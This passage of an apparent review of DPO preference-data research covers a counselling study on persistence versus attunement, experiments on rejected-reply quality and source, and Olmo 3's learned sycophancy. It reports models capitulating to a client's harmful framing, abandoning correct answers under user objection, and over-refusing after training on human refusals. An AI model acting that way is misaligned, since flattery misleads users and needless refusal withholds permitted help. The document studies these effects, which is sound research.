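| DPO, three-quarters confront | 1 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| DPO, all confront | 3 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| DPO, all confront, beta 0.05 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| SFT on chosen replies | 1 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
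| Added instruction, no training | – | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Beta is 0.5 in the first five rows. The 95% interval for a win-rate from one run is about ±0.08, so neighbouring rows in the sweep from capitulation to confrontation are too close to tell apart. The two ends do seem to differ. With the same random seed, persistence was 0.52 when the rejected responses capitulated and 0.38 when they were confrontational, a gap that would seldom arise by chance.

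One test context illustrates the loss of persistence. A client says he doesn't drink many beers in a row but has five or six over an evening. The untrained model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about that. The model trained against confrontation tells him he has made a good point and agrees that the way he drinks matters more than the total. The judge lowered the persistence score only from 3 to 2, although the scoring instructions specify a 0 for a reply that accepts a client's harmful framing as simply correct.

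In another context, a student says that drinking is normal at university. The untrained model's reply is a question about whether drinking might be affecting the student's health, studies or relationships. The trained model's reply is that it is fine not to be concerned and good to be talking about it. Attunement rises from 1 to 3, but the reply no longer includes the question about possible harm.

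Chen and colleagues also counted stock phrases. After training against confrontation, the share of Qwen3-8B's replies with a directive phrase such as "you should" fell from 31.0% to 22.1%. The share with phrases that concede a point or hand over the decision rose only from 9.9% to 11.3%, so most of the measurable change in this model's wording was a drop in directive phrases.

Lowering beta to 0.05, which lets the trained model move further from the reference model, shifted the win-rates much more, to 0.26 for persistence and 0.73 for attunement. Chen and colleagues describe a steady increase as beta falls, but with the same seed the win-rates were identical at 0.3 and 0.5 (0.38 for persistence and 0.61 for attunement), so the evidence for an effect of beta is one run at the lowest setting.

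These win-rates don't show that the model swapped one failure for the other. On the original scales, 121 of the untrained model's 142 test replies were good, compared with 122 after training against confrontation and 123 after training against capitulation. Average persistence fell from 2.923 to 2.915. Chen and colleagues write in their list of contributions that a one-sided signal trades one failure for the other, but elsewhere they call the change a softening rather than blatant capitulation. The second description fits the numbers better, though the reply about the beers suggests the judge was slow to recognise capitulation.

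### The same cost on three models

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the other two models, building new sets of rejected responses from each model's own failures. The win rates for rejecting confrontation are averages over three runs, and those for rejecting capitulation come from one run each.

| Model | Rejected class | Pairs | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Confrontation | 527 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
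| Qwen2.5-7B | Confrontation | 700 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confrontation | 310 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | Capitulation | 499 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capitulation | 20 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Capitulation | 47 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The loss of persistence is the firmest result in the study. It appeared in all nine runs that rejected confrontation, with win-rates between 0.37 and 0.43, and eight of the nine were individually significant. The very small p-values that Chen and colleagues give for the combined runs somewhat overstate the evidence, because they assume 426 independent comparisons when the three runs used the same 142 contexts.

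The gain in attunement is less consistent. It is clear on Qwen3-8B, but Qwen2.5-7B became less persistent without becoming more attuned. On Llama-3.1-8B, none of the three runs was significant alone, and the combined result was significant only under that same assumption of independence.

The models also changed in different ways. Llama-3.1-8B used directive phrases in few replies both before (4.9%) and after. It reflected the client's words more often, in 66.2% of replies compared with 54.2%, and its replies became 13% shorter. Qwen2.5-7B's phrase counts changed little.

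All three models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and so are the datasets. Chen and colleagues do not extend the finding to larger models, other styles of counselling or sycophancy. They also limit it to settings where the person has chosen the goal, as clients in motivational interviewing have. A sales assistant that keeps returning to a purchase is also persistent, but making it less so might be an improvement.

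### Does the rejected class cause the loss?

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to optimising against confrontation. They think the moves that push a client also keep the conversation on the subject, so a model that learns to avoid pushing also stays on the subject less. The sweep supports this, since all its datasets share a pool of chosen replies and persistence falls as confrontational replies make up more of the rejected ones.

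The SFT result complicates the explanation because it shows that the chosen replies alone can make this model less persistent. SFT uses no rejected replies, yet it lowered persistence to 0.35, below the 0.40 from DPO against confrontation. Chen and colleagues count this run as a failure to reproduce the trade-off because attunement stayed at 0.52, but the run did reproduce the drop in persistence.

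The way they produced the chosen replies makes this plausible. The instructions to the model that wrote many of them forbid persuading, warning and unrequested advice. They allow at most one gentle question to keep the conversation open, and say that not every reply needs one. In one published pair, the client is attached to a morning coffee, and the chosen reply says that the coffee seems to be about more than caffeine and is an experience the client values. This reply scores 2 for persistence, well below the untrained model's average of 2.92.

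That reply is also doubtful by the standard from which the scales derive. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), which trained coders use to rate sessions of this kind, includes a rating for how well a counsellor avoids dwelling on reasons not to change. A counsellor who often reflects the benefits of the status quo gets a low score, however skilful the reflections. One reflection about coffee does no harm, but a model that learned from hundreds of similar replies could reflect such benefits too often.

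DPO against capitulation left persistence at 0.52, even though the chosen replies may pull the model towards softness. The capitulating replies may have counteracted that pull. Even a soft chosen reply is more persistent than a rejected reply that drops the subject, so the contrast within each pair favours persistence. A confronting rejected reply is at least as persistent as the chosen one, so the contrast no longer favours persistence. If this explanation is right, the type of rejected reply determines whether persistence falls, but the chosen replies contribute to the fall.

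Another possibility is that DPO against capitulation barely changed the model. The judge called 41 of the DPO model's 142 persistence comparisons a tie, compared with 6 for SFT. A model that writes much the same replies as before will score near 0.50 whatever its training data favour.

Another control, which Chen and colleagues didn't run, could separate these explanations. It would keep the same chosen replies but sample the rejected ones at random from the model's own output, good and bad together. At first, the effects of rejecting these replies would cancel out on average, so any early loss of persistence would come from the chosen ones.

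Their other argument relies on the added instruction for the untrained model to roll with resistance by reflecting the client's position and respecting their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. With this instruction, attunement reached 0.81, compared with 0.61 from DPO, and persistence was 0.45. They conclude that a model can become more attuned without losing persistence, and that the loss of persistence therefore comes from the optimisation.

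The figures for persistence are too close to support the second half of that claim. The 95% interval for the instruction runs from 0.37 to 0.53, which includes both no loss and a larger loss than DPO's. The comparison does show that the instruction increased attunement about three times as much as DPO did, with a similar or smaller loss of persistence. The instruction also names both aims, whereas the pairs that reject confrontation illustrate only one. The instruction's advantage could therefore come from a fuller statement of what the counsellor should do, and not only from the absence of training.

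### How far the effect depends on the failure profile

Chen and colleagues say that rejecting capitulation did so little because these models seldom capitulate, so training against it has almost nothing to change. The mathematics supports the general idea, but several features of the experiment would have hidden an effect if there was one.

On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the datasets that reject capitulation were very small. Training used 16 pairs per update and three passes through the data, so 20 pairs gave at most six updates, compared with about 130 for the 700 pairs that reject confrontation. The judge rated roughly two-thirds of the comparisons on these two models as ties. Chen and colleagues say these runs are not well-powered tests.

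Qwen3-8B had a full-sized dataset of 499 pairs, but the origin of its rejected replies is less clear. Chen and colleagues sampled four replies from the model for each of the 298 training contexts. If 8.5% of those replies capitulate, they would supply only about 100 rejected replies. Llama-3.1-8B, which capitulates almost as often, yielded just 47 pairs. The Qwen3-8B dataset therefore probably reused its rejected replies many times or included scripted ones, although Chen and colleagues say they used on-policy failures throughout. If it did include scripted replies, the two Qwen3-8B datasets differ in the source of the rejected replies as well as in the fault.

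A successful run would also have been hard to detect. With capitulation at 8.5%, if training replaced every capitulating reply with one that won its persistence comparison and changed nothing else, the win-rate would rise only from 0.50 to 0.54. That is well inside the interval for a single run. Failures were even rarer in the test itself, so the gain would probably have been smaller.

One result suggests that rejecting capitulation had some effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model won 17 persistence comparisons and lost 36, a significant difference (p = 0.009) in the opposite direction to the one intended. Soft chosen replies would explain this, but with 47 pairs and one run, the result may be due to chance.

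The loss of persistence didn't follow the confrontation rate. Qwen2.5-7B confronts in 60% of its replies and Llama-3.1-8B in 24%, yet their persistence win-rates were 0.39 and 0.38. If the failure profile governed the size of the effect, Qwen2.5-7B should have changed more, and its pairs, more than twice as many, should have widened the gap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They suggest that the gain in attunement may depend on how much of a model's confrontation was gratuitous and how much served the goal, but they leave this open.

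So the results fit a threshold better than a gradual effect. Training against a failure seems to matter only if the model commits it often enough. But this evidence comes from comparing two different failures in models that all commit one much more often than the other. A more direct test would start with a model that often capitulates and seldom confronts. If the explanation is right, using capitulation as the rejected response should change that model's replies a good deal, perhaps by making it pushier.

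Chen and colleagues' other evidence comes from a pilot on Qwen3-8B that used only scripted failures as rejected responses. The model learned to rank about 80% of the training pairs correctly, but its replies were about as good as the untrained model's. When confrontation was the rejected class, the win-rates were 0.48 for persistence and 0.54 for attunement. They conclude that only a model's own failures can change what it writes.

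However, the pilot also made one pass through the data instead of three, with half the learning rate of the main runs and a beta of 0.1. Another appendix gives the same two win-rates and attributes them to too small an update. Both the training settings and the source of the replies changed before the main runs, so the pilot can't show which of the two mattered. Experiments that vary only the source of the rejected replies are better evidence on that point.

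### Rejecting both failures

The two-feature illustration predicted that rejecting an even mix of the two failures would make replies both more persistent and more attuned. When half the rejected replies confronted the client, Qwen3-8B became more attuned (win-rate 0.58) but less persistent (0.42). Both shifts are borderline significant and come from one run. A win-rate also differs from the share of replies in a class, because a reply can lose a comparison and still be good. Even so, the persistence result is the opposite of what the illustration predicted.

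The illustration may understate how persistent lectures are. The error would have to be large, since a lecture would need to be more than twice as persistent as a good reply before an even mix reduced persistence. The mix may also have been even in number but not in effect. If the model would hardly ever write most of the capitulating replies, rejecting them would do little to change its output, and most of the change would come from the confronting half. Soft chosen replies, which the illustration leaves out, would lower persistence further.

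Chen and colleagues recommend a signal against both failures, but their mixed datasets show the same trade-off as the others. It might work better to balance the rejected replies by how often the model produces each kind, or to use chosen replies that are clearly persistent as well as kind. The study didn't test either approach.

### What the persistence comparison measures

Three people with two years of counselling training each scored 96 replies on the two scales without knowing where the replies came from. Their average kappa was 0.42 for attunement and only 0.13 for persistence. Two of them agreed fairly well on persistence (0.65), while the third gave much higher scores, especially to assertive replies.

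Chen and colleagues say that this coder confused persistence with pushiness, but the coder may have applied the scale more or less as written. The researchers told the automatic judge that a reply can lecture and still score 3, and confrontation is by definition a persistent reply that fails on attunement.

The win-rates come from a much shorter instruction than the scales do. The evaluating judge was asked only which reply better keeps the session's goal alive, and did not have to quote the relevant words. If it tends to favour the pushier of two replies, any training that makes a model less pushy will look like a loss of persistence. The human coders also compared 50 pairs of replies, and their majority agreed with the judge on 76% of the decided pairs for persistence and 71% for attunement. Random errors at that rate would only blur a real difference, but a consistent bias towards pushier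 replies could create a false one.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B count somewhat against that explanation, because the model's persistence fell while its use of directive phrases hardly changed. The reply about the beers is also a real concession, not just a gentler way of raising the subject. That one example would not be enough to trust the judge, but together with the Llama results it makes it unlikely that the whole loss is an artefact.

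The loss of persistence may not make the counselling worse. Chen and colleagues scored the human therapists in AnnoMI on the same scales. Persistence averaged 1.66 in the good sessions and 1.95 in the bad ones, while attunement averaged 1.56 and 0.49. Qwen3-8B started at 2.92 for persistence, far above either group, so its score could fall a little and it would still mention the goal more than a skilled counsellor does.

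Scoring one reply at a time makes this harder to judge. Moyers and colleagues recommend rating a 20-minute stretch of a session, and accept that a counsellor will sometimes build rapport by attending to a client's reasons for not changing. Agreeing with the client about the beers might be sensible if the next reply returned to the subject, but a failure otherwise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a concession can be strategic, but their test stops before the client answers.

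## How good, how close and whose: experiments on the quality and source of rejected replies

Chen and colleagues varied what was wrong with the rejected replies. Most experiments on preference data instead vary how bad the rejected reply is, how closely it resembles the chosen one, or which model wrote it. These experiments seem to reach conflicting conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

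### Better chosen replies or worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues used DPO's optimal solution to argue that the quality of rejected replies matters little once they differ clearly from the chosen ones. To test this, they collected five replies to each prompt and had a reward model rank them. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on different pairings. In one series, the rejected reply was always the worst of the five, and they varied the chosen reply from second worst to best. In the other, the chosen reply was always the best, and they varied the rejected reply from second best to worst.

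The table shows how many points each score changed from the start of each series to its end. UltraFeedback supplied 41,633 prompts and Open Assistant 4,603. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates adjusted for length, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Test | UltraFeedback, better chosen | UltraFeedback, worse rejected | Open Assistant, better chosen | Open Assistant, worse rejected |
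|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +10.7 | +2.9 | +5.7 | +1.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +6.1 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| MMLU | +3.4 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| IFEval | +0.9 | +1.4 | +5.8 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | 0.0 |

The Open Assistant results support Pan and colleagues' conclusion. The UltraFeedback results are less clear, because most of the advantage of improving the chosen replies comes from AlpacaEval 2, and changing the rejected replies made at least as much difference on IFEval and GSM8K. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected replies get worse, but on UltraFeedback three of the five scores rise at every step.

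Both series also widen the gap between the two replies, so Pan and colleagues ran a further test that kept the chosen replies identical and changed only the gap. Widening it by 1.6 points on the reward model's scale raised AlpacaEval 2 by 1.4 points, and widening it by 3.2 in another dataset raised it by 0.8. When the gap stayed about the same and the chosen replies improved by 2 to 3 points, AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7 to 9. (The rejected replies improved too in that comparison, since the gap couldn't otherwise stay the same.)

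Their strongest evidence is a comparison with SFT. The untrained model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2. SFT on the best UltraFeedback replies, which uses no rejected replies, raised this to 35.8, and DPO with the worst replies as the rejected ones raised it to 36.5. In this experiment, imitating the chosen replies was enough to get nearly all the gain.

### Weak replies over weaker ones

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that DPO can improve a model even when the chosen replies are no better than the model's own, so imitation can't explain the gain. They removed from UltraFeedback every reply by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, and trained two Llama models on the rest. SFT on the chosen replies lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average over eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the full pairs raised it to 64.5.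 The smaller model's average was 57.8 before training, 54.0 with SFT and 59.0 with DPO.

Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, give a starker example from school mathematics. Tülu-3-8B-SFT solved 76.0% of the GSM8K problems. SFT on replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama lowered its score to 70.3%, and SFT on replies from a 1-billion-parameter Llama lowered it to 46.4%. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO to prefer the larger Llama's replies to the smaller one's raised its score to 81.5%.

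Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen in a much simpler model, logistic regression. A vector θ sorts random points x into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct vector, θ*. A student θ₀ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, θ_c, to those of a less accurate teacher, θ_r. With labels of 0 or 1, the update for one point is (y_c − y_r)x. Averaged over all points, it is proportional to

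$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with θ*. The student improves if

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle>0$$

where e₀ and e_v are the parts of the student's direction and of v that are perpendicular to θ*. The first term is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better of the two, however weak both are. The second does harm when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so this term is usually small. Language models that learned from similar text may share errors, which makes the assumption less safe for them.

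The method also worked in a full-scale training recipe. Geng and colleagues took chosen replies from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and rejected ones from the 1.5-billion version. Training on these pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the preference data that Tülu's developers had built with much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge raised it to 63.0.

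Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, always using the larger model's replies as the chosen ones. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected replies grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen replies beyond the student's own level added little. The student got worse in two pairings, where the chosen replies came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32-billion or 14-billion model. During those runs, both the chosen and rejected replies became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both replies are much better than the student's, making them less likely suppresses good behaviour.

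Pan and colleagues trained the same student, and it kept improving as the chosen replies got better. The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement, since most of the gain was on AlpacaEval 2. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, the results were again similar except on AlpacaEval 2, so that test seems unusually sensitive to how a developer selects replies.

### Close in wording and close in quality

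Chosen and rejected replies that differ widely in quality usually differ in many other ways too, such as length, tone and layout. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tried to remove these other differences. In their method, CLAIR, the model being trained writes the rejected reply, and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, revises it as lightly as possible to make the chosen one. In one example, the model says that two of five restaurants in a table are in Paris. The revision keeps the outline of the answer and corrects the number to three.

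D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared these pairs with three other datasets for the same 32,000 prompts. In one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new reply instead of revising the model's. In another it judged between two of the model's own replies, and in the third between replies from other models. The table shows how much training on each dataset changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's starting score of 41.45 on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. They tested the model after each of 18 passes through the data. Picking the best of 18 results makes every method look better than it is, so the averages are the better guide.

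| Pairs | DPO, best | DPO, average | APO-zero, best | APO-zero, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reply, revised | +0.55 | −1.68 | +7.65 | +2.93 |
| Own reply, new reply by stronger model | −5.00 | −6.94 | −1.70 | −2.72 |
| Two own replies, judged | +4.00 | +0.56 | +4.65 | +0.02 |
| Two replies from other models, judged | +1.10 | −0.74 | +0.80 | −1.99 |

APO-zero is their alternative to the DPO loss. With r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected replies, it is

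$$\mathcal{L}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)$$

Making the rejected reply less likely can reduce this loss by at most 0.5, so any further reduction has to come from making the chosen reply more likely.

The first two rows make the cleanest comparison, because the rejected replies are the same and GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen one. Under both losses, training on revised pairs gave scores about five points higher on average. But with DPO, revised pairs gave worse results than the model's own judged replies, and on a later version of the test the two were level. The finding that models learn best from small, controlled differences therefore depends on changing the loss as well as the data.

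The second row is hard to explain under either earlier account. The chosen replies were excellent and much better than the rejected ones, yet DPO made the model much worse, while SFT on the same chosen replies improved it slightly. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a contrastive loss trains the model on any difference between chosen and rejected replies, and many differences between GPT-4 Turbo's replies and Llama's have nothing to do with quality. The model also had plenty of opportunity to learn these differences, because training made eighteen passes through the data, where one to three is more usual.

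Even revised pairs contain unrequested differences. In the restaurant example, the revision has a longer closing paragraph. DPO on the revised pairs lengthened the model's replies by 966 characters on average, compared with 341 for DPO on the model's own judged replies.

*TAB-PO* (2026) describes a further problem with near-identical pairs in tasks where a model extracts information into a fixed format. The tokens before the first difference cancel in the margin, but the shared tokens after it follow different text, so their gradients no longer cancel. Most of these later tokens are punctuation and field names, and they contribute part of the DPO gradient. The margin can grow while the correct label becomes less likely. This is in addition to the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found with similar pairs.

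Other researchers define closeness by quality instead of wording. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* divides UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two replies' ratings, and trains on 5,000 pairs from each. Under ordinary DPO, the pairs with the smallest gaps trained more slowly and gave worse results. This doesn't contradict D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, because two replies with nearly equal ratings can differ in every sentence, while a revision that changes one number can turn a wrong answer into a right one. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure that reflects both kinds of closeness by comparing the gap in reward with the total difference between the replies, counted in edits and in their probabilities under the reference model. The hypothesis is that training works better when the wanted difference makes up more of the total.

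A test on code completion suggests that training on plausible errors works better than training on obvious ones. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) sorts invented code into three levels by how easily it passes for real, with 5,000 examples at each level. Training on the least convincing level gave 32.7% exact matches on a test of such errors, compared with 37.4% for the middle level and 37.7% for the most convincing, so nearly all of the improvement came between the first two levels.

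### The worst sample or a moderately bad one

A common way to build preference pairs is to sample several replies from the model, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that increasing the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 brought no steady gain on AlpacaEval 2 and made some models worse.

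To find out why, they sampled 200 replies for each prompt and calculated the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the rewards. They then picked seven replies per prompt, those with the lowest and highest rewards and those nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, which give 21 pairs. They trained a separate model on each pairing, starting from four base models.

Rejecting the reply at μ − 2σ worked better than rejecting the lowest one. Pairing it with a chosen reply at μ + 2σ brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 48.2%, about 3 points above the usual recipe. Preferring μ + 2σ to μ + σ, a much smaller gap, gave only 34.6%. Among the pairings whose training loss Xiao and colleagues tracked, the highest reply with the lowest produced the lowest loss, and they suspect overfitting. The very lowest samples may also be bad in ways that are easy to spot and rare in practice, so learning to avoid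 them would change little.

If rewards follow a normal distribution, a "moderately bad" reply at μ − 2σ is still worse than about 98% of samples, and the lowest of 200 lies around μ − 2.7σ. As a shortcut, Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the lowest of five random samples, which on average lies only about 1.2σ below the mean. This milder negative still worked, and with it the results improved as they drew more samples for the chosen side. The exact position of the rejected reply therefore seems to matter less than avoiding both extremes.

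### The model's own replies and other people's

In 2024, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared many training methods on small artificial problems and on language models. Sampling replies from the current model and lowering the probability of bad replies both helped, and combining them helped more than either did alone. They mattered most when the starting model seldom wrote the best replies. If it already wrote them often, supervised training could be enough.

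Later results for on-policy data are more mixed. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that on-policy data was three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. Its proposed explanation is that a model needs varied examples early in preference training and high-quality ones later. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics. It makes little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, which are closer to counselling.

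Mixing the model's own replies with replies from other models often works better than using either alone. *AIR* (2025) compares datasets with the same distribution of quality gaps. Training on pairs with one reply from each source gave scores 1.38 points higher than training on pairs from other models only, and 2.56 points higher than training on pairs from the model only.

Either side of those mixed pairs could be the model's own, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected side. Pan and colleagues came closer by generating rejected replies with the model being trained and mixing them into the UltraFeedback data. With high-quality chosen replies, a 10% share of these rejected replies raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4. Doubling the share added nothing, and TruthfulQA fell by about 2 points. With poorer chosen replies, AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. The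 4.9-point gain with high-quality chosen replies is larger than the 2.9 points gained by making the rejected replies as bad as possible. By this measure, who wrote the rejected reply mattered more than how bad it was. This qualifies Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the rejected side plays a minor part.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason why the source of rejected replies could matter. Two policies can agree on every reply in the dataset and reach the same minimum loss, yet behave quite differently on all other replies. If a weaker model or a script supplies the rejected replies, the trained model's typical failures may be among those other replies, as perhaps happened with the scripted failures in the counselling pilot. Sampling rejected replies from the model itself puts its typical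 failures in the dataset.

### Two ways to write a refusal

Chosen replies can also cause trouble when they are far from the model's own writing. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of building pairs to make a small model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili refuse unsafe requests. In the first, the chosen reply is a refusal written by a person, and the rejected reply comes from the model after SFT. In the second, the chosen reply is the same model's own refusal, generated with a system prompt instructing it to refuse.

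Li and colleagues trained the model towards its own refusals rather than human ones. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model assigned their wording a low probability. Training towards them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, while training towards its own refusals avoided both problems. The paper gives no figures for either scheme, so the size of the effect is unknown.

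Their published example, in which a user asks how to make a computer virus, suggests another possible cause. The human-written refusal apologises and invites a different question, without mentioning viruses. The model's own refusal says that it can't give steps for creating computer viruses. A preference for the human-written wording could more easily spread to harmless questions, because that wording would fit any request.

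### What the rejected side does during a run

The experiments so far compare finished models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, looked at what each side of the pair contributes along the way. They took the final model's replies to new prompts and returned to earlier checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from during training. At each one they calculated

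$$\delta=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

where the first loss is low when the model gives the final replies a high probability, and the second is the training loss. A positive δ means that the next update moves the model towards where it eventually ended up. Gradients add, so the part that raises chosen replies and the part that lowers rejected replies each get their own score.

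They applied this to Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B during DPO on UltraFeedback. For prompts like those in training, the chosen part contributed most of the model's movement towards its final replies, and the rejected part didn't clearly contribute. For prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the chosen part at first moved the model towards its final replies while the rejected part held it back, but these roles reversed later in training.

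Removing the rejected part early in training lowered the model's win rate, and so did removing the chosen part late. Wang and colleagues interpret this as regularisation, with each part stopping the other from going too far. They also built a version of DPO that shifts weight from the chosen part to the rejected part during training, and it beat ordinary DPO on all the models they tried. This is slightly at odds with the previous result, because the schedule starts with no weight on the rejected part and so also removes it early. However, it also doubles the weight of the chosen part, which may compensate.

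These results could help explain why the rejected side looks unimportant in some tests, since its influence on the final replies appeared only late in training and on less familiar prompts. But δ measures movement towards the final model, regardless of that model's quality. The less familiar prompts were also ordinary requests for help, in which no user resisted or objected.

### Average quality and the direction of one behaviour

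Geng and colleagues ran one experiment on how many bold section headings a model puts in a reply, a behaviour that is easy to count. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per reply.

| Training | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
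| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |

In the two middle rows, the chosen replies have three headings and only the rejected replies differ. Almost nothing changed when the rejected replies also had three headings, but when they had two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, which goes far beyond anything in the chosen or rejected replies. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen replies after DPO, and that may still hold for overall quality.

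Reversing every preference in a dataset can barely change a benchmark average. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own replies to those of the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family, and then trained it with the two sides swapped. The average over eight tests was 64.3 in the first case and 63.2 in the second, compared with 63.9 before training.

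The findings on quality and on contrast therefore conflict less than they first appear to, because the experiments measured different things. Pan and colleagues measured general ability and chat quality. Good chosen replies contribute directly to both, and replacing one poor rejected reply with another changes them little. The heading experiment measured a single feature, and the contrast determined whether it rose, fell or stayed the same. Chen and colleagues' counselling results show the same split on a smaller scale. Qwen3-8B gave almost the same number of good replies after training with either class of rejected reply, but its tendency to keep the goal in view differed.

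Two sources of replies may differ in ways the developer did not intend. Geng and Lambert report that when they applied delta learning to Olmo 3, some models gave their name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. They describe a model that scored better on hallucination tests while seeming to hallucinate more, apparently because of a length bias in the pairs. A stronger and a weaker teacher can also differ in how readily they agree with a user who is wrong.

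## Sycophancy learned from pairs that contain none

Replies from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B make up about half of Olmo 3's preference data. When a user objects to a correct answer, Qwen3-32B switches to a wrong one 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B does so 0.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues found that DPO passed this difference on to Olmo 3 7B and magnified it, although they could find no pair in the data in which a model gives in to an objection.

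### The two-turn test

The test uses MMLU questions, and after the user objects to its first answer, the model must answer again with a single letter. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions that all 49 models and checkpoints in the study answered correctly at first, so a wrong second answer always means the model abandoned a correct one. The questions are therefore easy, since even Qwen3-0.6B answered them all correctly. The study tested each question with 11 different objections, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", and the sycophancy rate is the average over all 11.

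Olmo 3 7B gave in to objections 12.5% of the time after SFT. The rate rose to 31.6% after DPO and stayed about the same (33.0%) after reinforcement learning. It rose for ten of the 11 objections, and the other one never worked. The rate also depended heavily on the wording of the objection, ranging from 0% to 92% after DPO.

Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a particular wrong option. The SFT model already gave in to these 97.5% of the time, and DPO left the rate almost unchanged at 96.7%. So DPO extended an existing fault to vaguer objections, which the SFT model had mostly resisted.

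Some of the objections, such as "Try again", are also instructions. A model that has to reply with one letter can follow them only by giving a wrong answer. Part of the increase may therefore come from a stronger tendency to follow instructions rather than to agree with the user, and the test can't separate the two.

### What the teachers' rates predict

Olmo 3's preference data have three parts. About 125,000 pairs come from delta learning, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen reply and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked better and worse replies from a pool of 23 open models. The last 10,000 are multi-turn pairs. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on the delta-learning part alone, its sycophancy rate reached 35% (their appendix gives 38.1%). When they trained it on the GPT-judged part alone, the rate was 21.1%.

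Another experiment tested whether the teachers were responsible by keeping the delta-learning prompts and having other models write the replies. It used nine teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families to train 15 new students, always pairing teachers from the same family.

DPO's optimum depends on the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions, which suggests a way to predict the result. If one teacher writes every chosen reply and another writes every rejected one, the implicit reward for giving in should depend on how many times more often the first teacher gives in than the second. Blank and colleagues approximate this reward by ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the teachers behind the chosen and rejected replies give in when tested. For Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the ratio is about 22.5 and its logarithm is 3.1.

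This log-ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation in the final sycophancy rate across the students (R² = 0.76). The table shows some of the pairs, with rates in per cent.

| Chosen teacher (rate) | Rejected teacher (rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | 2.2 | 36.5 |
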